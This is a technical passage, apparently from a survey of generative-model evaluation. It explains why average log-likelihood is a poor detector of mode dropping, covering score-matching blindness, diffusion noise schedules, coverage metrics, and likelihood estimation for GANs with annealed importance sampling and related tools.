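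The argument works for densities very close to zero, but a mode can almost vanish from the samples long before its density gets that low. Take ten modes that each hold a tenth of the data, and a model that has learned the shape of every one. It gives one mode a hundredth of its probability instead of a tenth and shares the rest equally, so each of the others gets 0.11. The density is ten times too low at examples from the first mode and 1.1 times too high everywhere else. Compared with a perfect model, the average log-likelihood changes by

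$$0.1\log(0.1) + 0.9\log(1.1) \approx -0.230 + 0.086 = -0.144 \text{ nats}.$$

If the model has not learned the shape of that mode at all, and each example from that mode scores 300 nats too low, the average falls by about 30 nats. The table shows both cases and some in between.

| Share of samples from a mode with 10% of the data | Change for that mode's examples (nats) | Change in the average (nats) |
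|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.69 | −0.02 |
| 1% | −2.30 | −0.14 |
| 0.1% | −4.61 | −0.37 |
| One in a million | −11.5 | −1.06 |
| Practically none, shape not learned | −300 | −29.9 |

The model in the fourth row has dropped the mode, producing it only once in a million samples, yet it loses only about one nat. For a lower mode weight alone to cause a loss of 300 nats per example, the weight would have to fall to about $10^{-131}$. Losses that large come instead from modeling the images themselves poorly. On a digit with 784 pixels, an error of 0.4 nats per pixel is enough.

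A smaller missing mode also lowers the average log-likelihood less. If the mode holds 0.1% of the data, like one class among a thousand, a deficit of 300 nats on each of its examples lowers the average by only 0.3 nats. Ordinary differences between models are far larger. Theis and colleagues note that two models' log-likelihoods can differ by thousands of nats on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. A model could easily drop a class and still score higher than another because it predicts pixel noise a little better.

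### A mixture that hides the fault

Theis and colleagues give a more general argument, which they take from van den Oord and Dambre. Let $p$ be a good density model and $q$ a bad generator. Build a third model that draws each sample from $p$ with probability 1% and from $q$ otherwise. Its density is at least $0.01\,p(x)$ whatever $q$ is, so

$$\log\big[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\big] \ge \log p(x) - \log 100.$$

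Since $\log 100$ is about 4.61, the mixture scores at most 4.61 nats below the good model on every image, even though 99% of its samples come from the bad one. In the original argument $q$ is something like white noise, and anyone who looked at the samples would notice. But $q$ could also be a generator that makes realistic 1s and nothing else. The mixture would then produce a 2 only about once in a thousand samples and still have an excellent likelihood.

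The mixture's loss can be far below the limit of 4.61 nats. For example, if $p$ is perfect and $q$ drops one of ten equal modes but matches the other nine, the mixture is the model in the third row of the table and loses 0.37 nats.

Whether this is a defect of likelihood depends on what the model is used for. A model's log-likelihood determines how many bits a compression program based on it needs, and the mixture needs at most 6.6 bits more per image than the good model. Theis and colleagues point out that the mixture also works well for classifying images or filling in missing pixels. $p$ usually assigns a real image a vastly higher density than $q$ does, so the mixture behaves almost exactly like $p$. All these tasks start from an existing image. Mode dropping concerns the images a model generates from scratch, and 99% of the mixture's samples come from $q$.

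A model can also have a very poor likelihood without dropping any mode. One example is a program that replays MNIST training digits at random, adding noise too faint to notice (a standard deviation of 0.01, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1). If an unseen digit typically differs from the nearest stored one by 0.1 per pixel, the program assigns it a log density of about −36,000 nats. This score correctly shows that the program has learned nothing beyond its stored examples, but it would be wrong to infer that digit classes are missing.

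### Likelihoods without an upper limit

Li and Malik's argument has another gap; it assumes that when one density in the product is near zero, no other can grow large enough to make up for it. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, proved that a density can grow that large in many latent-variable models for continuous data, because the likelihood has no upper limit.

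Their construction uses a VAE whose decoder outputs both a predicted image and a variance. The decoder predicts the same training image for every hidden vector, but the variance is close to 1 for hidden vectors on one side of a plane and close to $e^{-2\alpha}$ for those on the other. With 784 pixels, the second group raises the log density of the chosen image by about 784 nats each time $\alpha$ increases by 1. The first group keeps the densities of all the other training images above a fixed minimum. The total log-likelihood of the training set therefore grows without limit, although about half of the model's samples are copies of a single image and the rest are the same image under heavy noise.

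Mattei and Frellsen link this to mode collapse, since the distribution has a single peak at the chosen image. They think unconstrained training is likely to move toward such solutions, though the theorem proves only that they exist. Setting a minimum variance removes the problem. With a minimum of 0.01, for instance, no 784-pixel image can score above about 1,085 nats. Models that output probabilities for black-and-white pixels do not have the problem, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

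Scoring this particular model on held-out images would reveal the problem, because those images receive only the low density of the broad half. However, a model can still inflate its held-out score by putting arbitrarily narrow spikes of density on the whole numbers used to store pixel values. Theis and colleagues therefore recommend adding uniform noise to the pixel values before fitting or scoring a density.

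### Score matching and the weights of modes

Some models, diffusion models among them, fit the slope of the log density instead of the log density itself. This slope is known as the *score*, which has nothing to do with a likelihood score, and fitting it is called score matching. The method is convenient because one never has to compute the constant that makes a density integrate to 1. Score matching minimises the Fisher divergence,

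$$J = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}\big\|\nabla\log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \nabla\log p_{\text{model}}(x)\big\|^2.$$

The convenience has a price when modes lie far apart. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) observed that if two parts of the data do not touch, score matching is "completely blind" to how the model divides its probability between them. Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, worked out the case of two Gaussians with variance $\sigma^2$, centred at $-\mu$ and $\mu$. The score of the mixture is

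$$-\frac{x+\mu}{\sigma^2} + r(x)\,\frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2},$$

where $r(x)$ is the probability that a point at $x$ came from the right-hand Gaussian. The weights of the modes enter only through $r(x)$, which is almost exactly 0 near the left mode and almost exactly 1 near the right one. With $\mu = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$, reversing the weights from 20:80 to 80:20 only moves the point where $r(x)$ crosses one half from −0.14 to 0.14. Almost no data lie there to reveal the change.

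Wenliang and Kanagawa compared an equal mixture with one that gave the left mode a weight of 0.1 and found a Fisher divergence of about $4\times10^{-8}$. With a weight of 0.001, the divergence was still below $10^{-6}$. It was also small, at $1.6\times10^{-6}$, when the data had a single mode and the model put 99.9% of its probability in a second, distant mode that the data lacked.

When a model misses a mode completely, the gradient of its log density is wrong at every example in that mode, so the Fisher divergence can be large. For two equal modes with variance 1 and centres 10 apart, a model with only one of them has a Fisher divergence of about 25. If the model produces the second mode with the right shape, but only once in a million samples, the divergence drops to about 0.003. The forward KL for that second model is still 6.2 nats, so likelihood is much more sensitive than Fisher divergence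 to a mode that is almost missing.

Zhang, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching*, showed that when there is zero density between the modes, the divergence is exactly zero, rather than just small, for every choice of nonzero weights. Their remedy is to mix both distributions with a broad Gaussian that fills the gap, fit the score of the mixture, and subtract the Gaussian afterwards. On data from four Gaussians with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, this reduced the KL divergence between data and model from 3.52 to 0.17 nats. These examples were two-dimensional, where one broad Gaussian can easily fill the gaps.

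### How noise helps diffusion models

Diffusion models can still learn the modes' weights from the noisier levels, where the modes overlap, because noise does not change the share of the data that started in each mode. In the usual scheme, the data also shrink towards zero as the noise grows. If two equal modes have variance 1 and centres 10 apart, about three examples in 100,000 lie within 1 of the midpoint. Once shrinking has brought the centres 2 apart, with the added noise keeping each mode's variance at 1, about 48% of the noisy examples lie within that distance. A wrong weight then changes the gradient where there are plenty of data.

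Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, measured how much of this information survives in the training loss. Let $\gamma^*$ be the true weight of one of two modes and $\gamma$ the weight in a model that is otherwise correct. Their sensitivity index is

$$L(\gamma^*) = \inf_{\gamma}\frac{\text{loss}(\gamma,\gamma^*)}{(\gamma-\gamma^*)^2},$$

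where the loss is the squared error in the score, averaged over noise levels. The squared error in the weight can then be at most the loss divided by $L$. For two Gaussians, they proved that $L$ has a lower bound that does not depend on the number of dimensions. In their numerical example, with centres 9 apart, the squared error in the weight was at most a few times the loss. That is reassuring for a very well-trained model, but a loss of 0.01 would guarantee only that the weight is within about 0.2 of the truth.

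The index also depends on the noise schedule, which sets how quickly noise grows from step to step. If noise grows quickly through the levels at which the modes overlap, those levels make up little of the average and $L$ falls. Dennehy and colleagues tested this on MNIST 1s and 8s, which they first compressed with a small autoencoder. 1s made up 40% of the data. With an ordinary schedule, the share of 1s among the samples had a relative error of 1%. When they altered the trained model's schedule so that the index fell by a factor of 10, the error rose to 31%, though the samples looked about as good as before.

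A related test on Gaussians used the exact score, so there was no training error. Schedules with a low index still gave the modes the wrong weights because the sampler took only 100 steps, although the centre and spread of each mode came out well. Samplers that take fewer steps to save time may therefore shift the balance between modes without any visible sign. The experiments used only two modes and small models, so the size of this effect in large image generators remains an open question.

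Other recent work gives less reason to think that noise solves the problem. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) points out that the objective is an average over noise levels, and that at levels where the modes are still separate it contains no information about their weights. The overall objective may therefore remain insensitive to the weights. The paper also shows that matching second derivatives of the log density does not help. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) notes that earlier proofs do not cover models that must learn the positions and weights of the modes together, as an image generator must.

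### Likelihood and coverage in diffusion models

With a suitable weight for each noise level, the training loss of a diffusion model becomes part of a bound on its log-likelihood. Many image generators use other weights, because the noise levels that matter most for likelihood have little effect on how an image looks. The network determines an image's overall composition at high noise levels. At very low levels, it adjusts pixel values by amounts that people can hardly see, but likelihood is extremely sensitive to these adjustments.

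Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, showed how far apart the two can be. They took one diffusion model known for good images, EDM, and one known for good likelihood, VDM. Their merged sampler starts with EDM and switches to VDM for the last, least noisy part. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of real and generated images in the feature space of a pretrained network. They reported likelihood as a cost in bits per pixel value. Lower is better for both. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

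| Model | Bits per pixel value | FID |
|---|---|---|
| EDM alone | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| EDM, then VDM | 2.63 | 2.01 |
| VDM alone | 2.64 | 9.37 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the drop from 3.21 to 2.63 bits per value equals about 1,235 nats per image. The FID barely changed, and the two models' images looked almost the same. A model that failed completely on one of ten classes, losing 300 nats on each example in that class, would lose 30 nats per image on average. The merged model and VDM alone have nearly the same likelihood but very different FIDs. So a difference in likelihood between two diffusion models is weak evidence about which has the better range of images.

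Likelihood and FID sometimes improve together. *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models* (2025) replaced ordinary score matching with an objective based on an approximate likelihood, which improved the likelihood and lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 3.12 to 2.71. The paper computes likelihood within its own approximation, so its values cannot be compared directly with those of other models. *Improved denoising diffusion probabilistic models with efficient non-diagonal covariance modeling* (2026) also improved likelihood, by modelling how pixels vary together at each denoising step, but describes the relation between likelihood and FID as loose. One common way of setting the noise variance tends to give good FIDs but poor likelihoods.

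These results don't measure coverage directly. FID rises both when images are poor and when kinds of image are missing, so VDM's 9.37 could reflect either. A proper test would compare the likelihoods of many diffusion models with their recall, or with the proportions of known classes among their samples. The results above suggest that likelihood would correlate only weakly with these measures unless the models predicted fine pixel detail about equally well.

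### Looking below the average

An average can hide a missing mode because higher scores on other examples offset the low scores on that mode. If a new model scores 10 nats higher than an old one on nine of ten equally sized classes and 90 nats lower on the tenth, the two models have the same average. Scores for individual examples, or averages for each class, show the difference.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make a similar point about language models with a quantity that carries over to images. For any number $N \ge 1$, they define

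$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x\sim\text{data}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{model}}(x)} \ge N\right],$$

the share of the data that the model makes at least $N$ times too rarely. Despite the name, lower is better. Forward KL is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, whereas $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ describes its upper tail. It is closely related to the definition of complete coverage by Zhong and colleagues, which requires that no example be too rare by more than a chosen factor. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence improved throughout training while $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ at times got worse.

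They also proved that $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}/\log(N/e)$ for $N \ge e$. In the example with a tenfold underweighted mode, the forward KL is 0.144 nats, so at most 11% of the data can be ten or more times too rare, and the actual figure is 10%. A model can therefore nearly lose one mode in ten and still have a KL divergence that small. The average can also exaggerate a fault. If a model gives zero probability to something that occurs once in a million examples, the forward KL is infinite, although the model misses only a millionth of the data.

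Nobody can compute $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ for photographs, because the density of the data is unknown. The raw log density of an image, or of a group of images, is a poor substitute. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* found that the probability of an image varies greatly with its content. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) ranked 12,000 generated images by likelihood and found that the highest-ranked images mainly showed simple objects on clean backgrounds. A class of plain images may therefore score higher than a class of cluttered ones even when the model has underweighted the plain class.

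A high score does not even show that the model learned the group. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, trained several density models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and then used them to score handwritten digits. One model, a normalizing flow called BNAF, gave unseen clothing an average of 1,906 nats and gave the digits 1,943, although it had never trained on digits. A high density for an image also does not mean that the model's samples will look like it. Diffusion models give their highest densities to cartoons and blurry pictures, but ordinary samplers do not produce these images, so *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* had to search for them. The chance of producing a kind of image depends on its density multiplied by the volume it occupies, and very simple images can occupy extremely little volume.

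A useful check therefore compares the model's scores for each group with those of a reference model trained on the same data. Subtracting the reference model's log density from the model's own on each held-out example cancels the unknown density of the data and much of the effect of image content. The differences can then be averaged within each class, style or other group. The lowest few per cent of all differences should be examined separately, in case the missing mode has no label. If a mode with 1% of the data scores 300 nats too low, the overall average falls by only 3 nats, but the lowest 1% of differences will lie around −300. The reference model must not have lost the same mode, so it helps to use several, preferably of different kinds.

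Just and Ghosal's results also compare the average log density of test examples with that of the model's own samples. The two should be equal if the model matches the data. For the larger of their two flows trained on clothing images, the samples averaged 1,978 nats and the test images 1,749. The gap shows that the model concentrates on images to which it assigns a higher density than it does to real ones, but it doesn't show which kinds of images the model neglects.

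These checks work best for a mode that the model cannot represent, where the deficit may be hundreds of nats. Underweighting is much harder to find. If a model generates a mode at a tenth of the correct rate, the log density of that mode's examples falls by only 2.3 nats, and slightly worse predictions of pixel noise in those examples would have the same effect. The mixture of Theis and colleagues passes even a check of every example, because no example can score more than 4.61 nats below its score under the good model. One has to draw samples to find out that 99% of the mixture's output comes from a generator with missing modes.

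## Estimating likelihood for generators without a density

A likelihood score requires a density, which a GAN or a moment-matching network does not have. The images GAN-50 generates lie on a surface of at most 50 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space. Density is probability divided by volume, and such a surface has no volume, so the density is infinite on it and zero everywhere else. Real digits almost never lie exactly on the surface, and a single zero makes the average log-likelihood minus infinity. Nearly every GAN would therefore get the same score, however many modes it covered.

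### Adding noise

The usual remedy is to give the surface some thickness. One treats each sample as the generator's output $G(z)$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on every pixel. The density becomes

$$p_\sigma(x) = \int \mathcal{N}\big(x;\, G(z),\, \sigma^2 I\big)\, p(z)\, dz,$$

where $\mathcal{N}(x; G(z), \sigma^2 I)$ is a Gaussian density centred on the generated image. The result is finite and positive for every image, but it now depends on $\sigma$.

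Suppose the closest image that a generator can make differs from a real digit by 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The integral averages over hidden vectors, so it can't exceed the value for the best one:

$$\log p_\sigma(x) \le -392\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{3.92}{\sigma^2}.$$

This limit is 60 nats for $\sigma = 0.05$, 693 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 443 for $\sigma = 0.2$. It is highest when $\sigma$ equals the error per pixel and falls towards minus infinity as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. The choice of $\sigma$ can change a score by hundreds of nats, so comparing two generators is fair only if $\sigma$ is set by the same rule for both.

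Nobody can compute the integral exactly for an ordinary neural network, so researchers estimate it by sampling hidden vectors.

### Kernel density estimation

The simplest estimator draws $K$ hidden vectors from $p(z)$, generates an image from each, and averages:

$$\hat p_\sigma(x) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \mathcal{N}\big(x;\, G(z_k),\, \sigma^2 I\big).$$

Kernel density estimation, also called the Parzen window method, places a Gaussian bump on every generated image and adds up the heights of the bumps at $x$.

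A few close matches make up almost the whole average, and random sampling rarely produces them. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an image that differs from the real digit by 0.1 per pixel contributes $e^{693}$, while one that differs by 0.2 contributes $e^{-483}$. If one hidden vector in a trillion gives the closer image, the true log density is about 665 nats. A million samples will almost certainly include no such vector, and if the best of them differs by 0.2, the estimate is at most −483 nats.

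A larger $\sigma$ reduces the error because more distant images contribute to the estimate. Wu and colleagues found that the estimator's accuracy fell sharply at small $\sigma$, so choosing $\sigma$ by this method is strongly biased towards large values.

Theis and colleagues showed that sample-based estimates of log-likelihood can be far off even for very small images. They fitted a Gaussian to patches of 6 by 6 pixels from CIFAR-10, so they knew the true log-likelihood, and found that getting close to it would take an infeasible number of samples. Researchers at the time typically used 10,000 samples for published results.

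This estimator's estimates are far too low, and they also don't rank models correctly. Theis and colleagues compiled estimates for MNIST, some of which are below.

| Source of the samples | Kernel density estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| Moment-matching network | 147 |
| Early diffusion model | 220 |
| GAN | 225 |
| Real training digits | 243 |
| Moment-matching network combined with an autoencoder | 282 |
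| k-means centres | 313 |

The model in the last row uses k-means to sort the training digits into 10,000 clusters, then draws its samples from the average images of those clusters. It can output only those 10,000 images, so its true log-likelihood is minus infinity, yet it scored 70 nats higher than real digits did.

This is probably because an average lies in the middle of its cluster. If the digits in a cluster vary independently around the centre with variance $s^2$ per pixel, the mean squared difference is $s^2$ between a test digit and the centre, but $2s^2$ between two digits. Removing the variety inside a mode therefore brings the samples closer to the test images and raises the estimate, whereas a score meant to detect within-mode collapse should fall.

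### Importance weighting and annealing

A VAE offers a better way to choose hidden vectors, because its encoder $q(z\mid x)$ proposes ones that could have produced $x$. Importance weighting draws from the encoder and divides by its density to correct for the uneven sampling:

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \frac{p(x\mid z_k)\,p(z_k)}{q(z_k\mid x)}\right].$$

With $K = 1$ this is the ordinary VAE training bound, and it gets tighter as $K$ grows. But if the encoder's distribution is too narrow or in the wrong place, the draws still miss the hidden vectors that contribute most to the likelihood, and the estimate is too low. An ordinary GAN has no encoder to supply these draws.

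Annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal introduced in 2001, can work without one. It moves gradually from hidden vectors drawn at random to ones that reproduce $x$, through a series of intermediate distributions proportional to

$$f_t(z) = p(z)\, p_\sigma(x\mid z)^{\beta_t},$$

with $\beta_t$ rising from 0 to 1. Here $p_\sigma(x\mid z)$ is the Gaussian density around $G(z)$. One run goes as follows:

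1. Draw $z_1$ from $p(z)$ and set a weight $w$ to 1.
2. For the next value of $\beta$, multiply the weight by
$$\frac{f_t(z_{t-1})}{f_{t-1}(z_{t-1})} = p_\sigma(x\mid z_{t-1})^{\beta_t - \beta_{t-1}}.$$
3. Move the hidden vector with a random update that leaves the distribution $f_t$ unchanged. Wu and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the log density, so the vector drifts towards images that resemble $x$.
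4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\beta$ reaches 1.

The expected value of the final weight is exactly $p_\sigma(x)$, and averaging over several runs makes the estimate steadier.

This works because the steps are small. In the example above, the two images' contributions differed by a factor of $e^{1176}$. Over 10,000 equal steps, the factor per step is $e^{0.12}$, or about 1.12, so no step depends on one extremely lucky draw. Without intermediate distributions, the method reduces to kernel density estimation.

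### Bounding the error from both sides

These estimators give the correct density on average, but people report its logarithm, and the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average. It can also be too high, but the chance that it exceeds the true log density by more than $b$ nats is below $e^{-b}$, which is 0.7% for 5 nats. So if two such estimates for the same image differ by a hundred nats, the higher one is almost certainly closer to the true value, though it may still be too low by an unknown amount.

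Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) added an upper bound in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*. They ran annealed importance sampling in reverse, starting from an exact draw from $p(z\mid x)$, the distribution of hidden vectors given the image. This gives an unbiased estimate of $1/p(x)$, and so an upper bound on $\log p(x)$ in the same probabilistic sense. An exact draw for a real image is as hard to get as the likelihood itself, but for an image the model has just generated, the hidden vector that produced it is an exact draw. For generated images, the gap between the forward and reverse estimates therefore bounds the error.

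The check uses only generated images, which is awkward for studying mode dropping. If a GAN never generates looped 2s, the check will never include one, so the error on real looped 2s remains unknown. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which annealed importance sampling behaved similarly on real and simulated data, but that doesn't guarantee it will here. Any extra error on real images would probably make the GAN's score too low and exaggerate its deficit.

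### Six networks on MNIST

Wu and colleagues used these tools to compare three ways of training the same generator. They trained a small network with 10 latent variables and a larger one with 50, each as a VAE, a GAN and a moment-matching network (GMMN). Every network had fully connected layers and Gaussian noise with one fixed variance for all pixels. The training set was 50,000 digits, with a little uniform noise added to the pixel values.

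They ran 16 chains with 10,000 intermediate distributions for each of 1,000 test digits and 1,000 training digits. They used a million samples for kernel density estimation and 200,000 for importance weighting, which took about the same computing time. The table gives average log-likelihoods in nats. The last column is the gap between the forward and reverse estimates on generated images.

| Network | Test, annealed | Training, annealed | Test, kernel density | Test, importance-weighted | Gap |
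|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-50 | 991 | 1,299 | 351 | 826 | 1.5 |
| GAN-50 | 627 | 648 | 300 | – | 10.0 |
| GMMN-50 | 593 | 607 | 277 | – | 1.1 |
| VAE-10 | 705 | 791 | 409 | 486 | 0.8 |
| GAN-10 | 329 | 347 | 260 | – | 0.9 |
| GMMN-10 | 347 | 359 | 263 | – | 0.6 |

The annealed estimates put VAE-50 ahead of GAN-50 by 364 nats, whereas kernel density estimation puts it ahead by only 51. Kernel density estimation also ranks VAE-50 below VAE-10, although the larger network is really 286 nats better. Enlarging the moment-matching network raises the annealed estimate by 247 nats but the kernel density estimate by only about 15. The errors in kernel density estimation are as large as the differences between models, so earlier comparisons that relied on it are weak evidence of which model fits better.

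The importance-weighted estimate was closer, but on test digits it was still too low by 165 nats for VAE-50 and 219 nats for VAE-10. The shortfall on training digits was much smaller, at least 33 nats, which suggests that the encoder had overfitted. The training curves for VAE-50 support this, since the importance-weighted score started to fall after 200 passes through the data while the annealed score held steady. Someone who saw only the importance-weighted curve might have attributed the fall to the generator instead of the encoder.

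The small VAE outscored both of the larger networks trained by other methods, so the training objective mattered more here than the extra capacity. Overfitting cannot explain the GAN's lower score either. GAN-50 scored only 21 nats higher on its training digits than on the test digits, while the difference for VAE-50 was 307 nats. Even on the training digits, GAN-50 scored 651 nats lower than VAE-50.

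### How much of the gap comes from missing modes

The most visible fault of GAN-50 was its skewed choice of digits: 37 1s and a single 2 in 100 samples. Wu and colleagues showed that this accounts for almost none of the 364-nat gap. Generating 2s ten times too rarely lowers the log-likelihood of a 2 by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, so a tenfold error in the class proportions explains at most 2.3 nats of the gap.

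Even that is generous, because only one test digit in ten is a 2. If the true rate of 2s were as low as 0.03%, which the sample does not rule out, each 2 would lose 5.8 nats and the average would fall by less than 0.6 nats. The rest of the gap must come from how the network models digits within each class.

Missing styles of digit could explain the gap, but so could a slightly poorer fit everywhere. When $\sigma$ matches the error per pixel, the limit given earlier falls by $784\log(r'/r)$ as that error grows from $r$ to $r'$. An increase of 59% lowers the limit by 364 nats. So if the closest image to a typical digit differed by 0.10 per pixel for VAE-50 and by 0.16 for GAN-50, that alone could explain the gap, even if both images were recognisably the same style of digit.

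Wu and colleagues looked for missing styles directly by keeping the hidden vectors from the end of the annealing runs. These vectors are approximate draws from $p(z\mid x)$, so passing them through the generator shows how closely it can reproduce a given digit. The VAEs reproduced the digits almost perfectly, except for a few from the test set. The GANs and moment-matching networks failed to reproduce some digits, including some from the training set.

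The study reconstructed 100 training images of 2s, the hardest class. GAN-10 turned many of them into a 1, 4, 7, 8 or 9. GAN-50 always returned a 2, but sometimes in a different style, so it seems to have lacked some ways of writing the digit. VAE-10 reproduced all 100. These reconstructions are the study's best evidence of mode dropping, and the likelihood scores alone would not have provided it.

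They also checked whether the noise model explained the gap between the VAEs and the other networks, since the VAEs had trained with Gaussian noise and the GANs had not. They scored each digit under whichever $\sigma$ gave it the highest likelihood. No noise distribution made by mixing Gaussians of different widths can beat that score. The scores of all six networks improved substantially, but not by enough to explain the gap.

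The absolute scores still depend heavily on the noise model. Another VAE, whose noise could vary between pixels and with the hidden vector, reached at least 2,200 nats, partly because it can learn that border pixels are nearly always black. That gain is over three times the gap between VAE-50 and GAN-50, so scores from different noise models are not comparable.

The evidence covers six small networks and one set of simple images. The error bars account for the choice of digits but not for variation between training runs. The reconstructions were judged by eye, without a count of missing styles. The draws were least reliable for GAN-50, whose gap was 10 nats. The annealing procedure also needs careful tuning. *Optimization of Annealed Importance Sampling Hyperparameters* (2022) reports estimates for one GAN on black-and-white MNIST that differ by hundreds of nats between sampler settings.

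### Generators with an exact density

One can avoid both the added noise and the estimation by making the generator reversible. Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, used normalizing flows, which have as many hidden numbers as pixel values and can turn any image back into its hidden vector $z = G^{-1}(x)$. The density then follows exactly:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial G^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

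The second term accounts for how much the generator stretches or squeezes space around the image. Such a network has a density and is easy to sample from, so the same design can be trained by maximum likelihood, against a discriminator, or with a weighted sum of both objectives. Grover and colleagues tried all three, using a Wasserstein GAN loss for the adversarial part. The table gives log-likelihood in nats for MNIST, where higher is better, and negative log-likelihood in bits per pixel value for CIFAR-10, where lower is better.

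| Training | MNIST, exact | MNIST, kernel density | CIFAR-10, exact | CIFAR-10, kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3,335 | 160 | 3.54 | 7.82 |
| Adversarial | 1,604 | −486 | 8.53 | 8.28 |
| Both | 3,343 | 64 | 4.21 | 7.79 |

Adversarial training lowered the log-likelihood on MNIST by 1,731 nats, even though the generator had the same design. This measurement did not involve adding noise to the output or estimating an integral, so the low likelihood of adversarially trained models is not merely a product of the methods that Wu and colleagues used. The scores on training and validation images were nearly the same, which is further evidence against memorisation. As adversarial training continued, the samples improved while the likelihood mostly fell.

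On CIFAR-10, the adversarial model had a negative log-likelihood of 8.53 bits per pixel value, where lower is better. Picking each of the 256 possible values uniformly at random would give 8, so by this measure the model fits real photographs worse than random noise does. Yet its Inception score, which uses a classifier to measure how recognisable and varied the images are, was the best of the three models at 5.76. The model trained by likelihood scored 2.92, and the one trained on the combined objective scored 3.90.

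Such extreme scores are hard to interpret as a count of missing modes. Huang, Makhzani and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* that exact scores for GANs can be as high as $10^{14}$ bits per pixel value. This is probably because adversarial training squeezes the output of a reversible generator until it is almost a thin surface. Real images just off the surface then get a tiny density, even if very similar images lie on it. Exact likelihood therefore has a milder form of the problem that the added noise was meant to solve.

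Kernel density estimation failed again when tested against the exact scores. On CIFAR-10 it ranked the combined objective first, although likelihood training was clearly better. It also reversed the order of those two on MNIST, where the true difference was only 8 nats.

Grover and colleagues then built a much cruder model by centering a Gaussian on every training image. With a suitable width, it beat the adversarial network on both likelihood and sample scores, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its samples are just training images with added noise, so a model can do well on both measures without learning anything beyond the stored examples.

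### Noise as part of the generator

Dieng, Ruiz and colleagues (2019), in *Prescribed Generative Adversarial Networks*, added Gaussian noise during training instead of only at scoring time. Their generator outputs an image plus noise, and training adjusts the amount of noise on each pixel. The discriminator receives real images with the same noise, so it can't tell the two apart by the noise alone. The model therefore has a density from the start, so training can add a term that rewards a more spread-out distribution.

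Dieng and colleagues still had to estimate the likelihood. For each test image, they searched for the most probable hidden vector, centred a Gaussian on it, and drew 2,000 hidden vectors from that Gaussian for importance weighting. They compared a VAE with the same generator design, their model without the extra term (called GAN below), and the full model. The scores are test log-likelihoods in nats, but they can't be compared with those of the six networks above because the image size, pixel scale and noise differ.

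| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 3,408 | 1,666 |
| GAN | 1,423 | 569 |
| Prescribed GAN | 1,433 | 1,032 |

On CIFAR-10 the extra term recovered 463 nats. Dieng and colleagues took the GAN's low score there as a sign of mode collapse, though a poorer fit to every kind of image could also have lowered the score. On MNIST the term gained only 9 nats, and the VAE still scored almost 2,000 nats higher. In separate tests on MNIST, Dieng and colleagues found that GANs produced all ten digit classes, and concluded that mode collapse alone does not explain the gap. That conclusion holds for whole classes, but the tests did not cover styles within a class, where GAN-50's failures occurred.

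Part of the gap may also come from the estimator. Dieng and colleagues found that the encoder they fitted to the GAN for scoring was much too narrow, which makes importance-weighted estimates too low. They widened the Gaussian by a factor of 1.2 but left a better solution to future work. When Huang and colleagues trained an encoder to evaluate GANs, the resulting bounds were useless and ranked the models wrongly. Annealed importance sampling gave much better bounds. They attribute the encoder's failure to the many separate groups of hidden vectors that can produce much the same image, which a single Gaussian cannot cover.

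### A range of noise levels

Any single value of $\sigma$ mixes two questions: how closely a generator can reproduce an image, and how rare the hidden vectors that do so are. Huang and colleagues separated them with rate–distortion curves, a tool from the theory of data compression. For each value of a parameter $\beta$, they consider the distribution

$$q_\beta(z\mid x) \propto p(z)\exp\big(-\beta\,\|x - G(z)\|^2\big).$$

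The *distortion* is the average squared error of the images from these hidden vectors. The *rate* is $\mathrm{KL}(q_\beta(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))$. Roughly, a rate of $R$ nats means that a fraction $e^{-R}$ of all hidden vectors give an image this close to $x$. At a rate of 30 nats, about one sample in $10^{13}$ would be this close.

Setting $\beta = 1/(2\sigma^2)$ gives the distribution of hidden vectors under Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Annealed importance sampling already passes through these distributions, so a single run yields the whole curve with about as much computation as one likelihood estimate. The estimated curve lies above the true one on average. In the main experiments, the gap between forward and reverse estimates was at most 0.5 nats for VAEs and 3.7 nats for GANs.

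VAEs reproduced MNIST digits more closely than GANs at medium and high rates. At low rates, where the images are close to ordinary samples, VAEs with many latent dimensions did worse. Huang and colleagues think much of such a VAE's latent space produces garbage. A likelihood score mainly reflects performance at high rates, so it can favour a VAE whose typical samples are poor.

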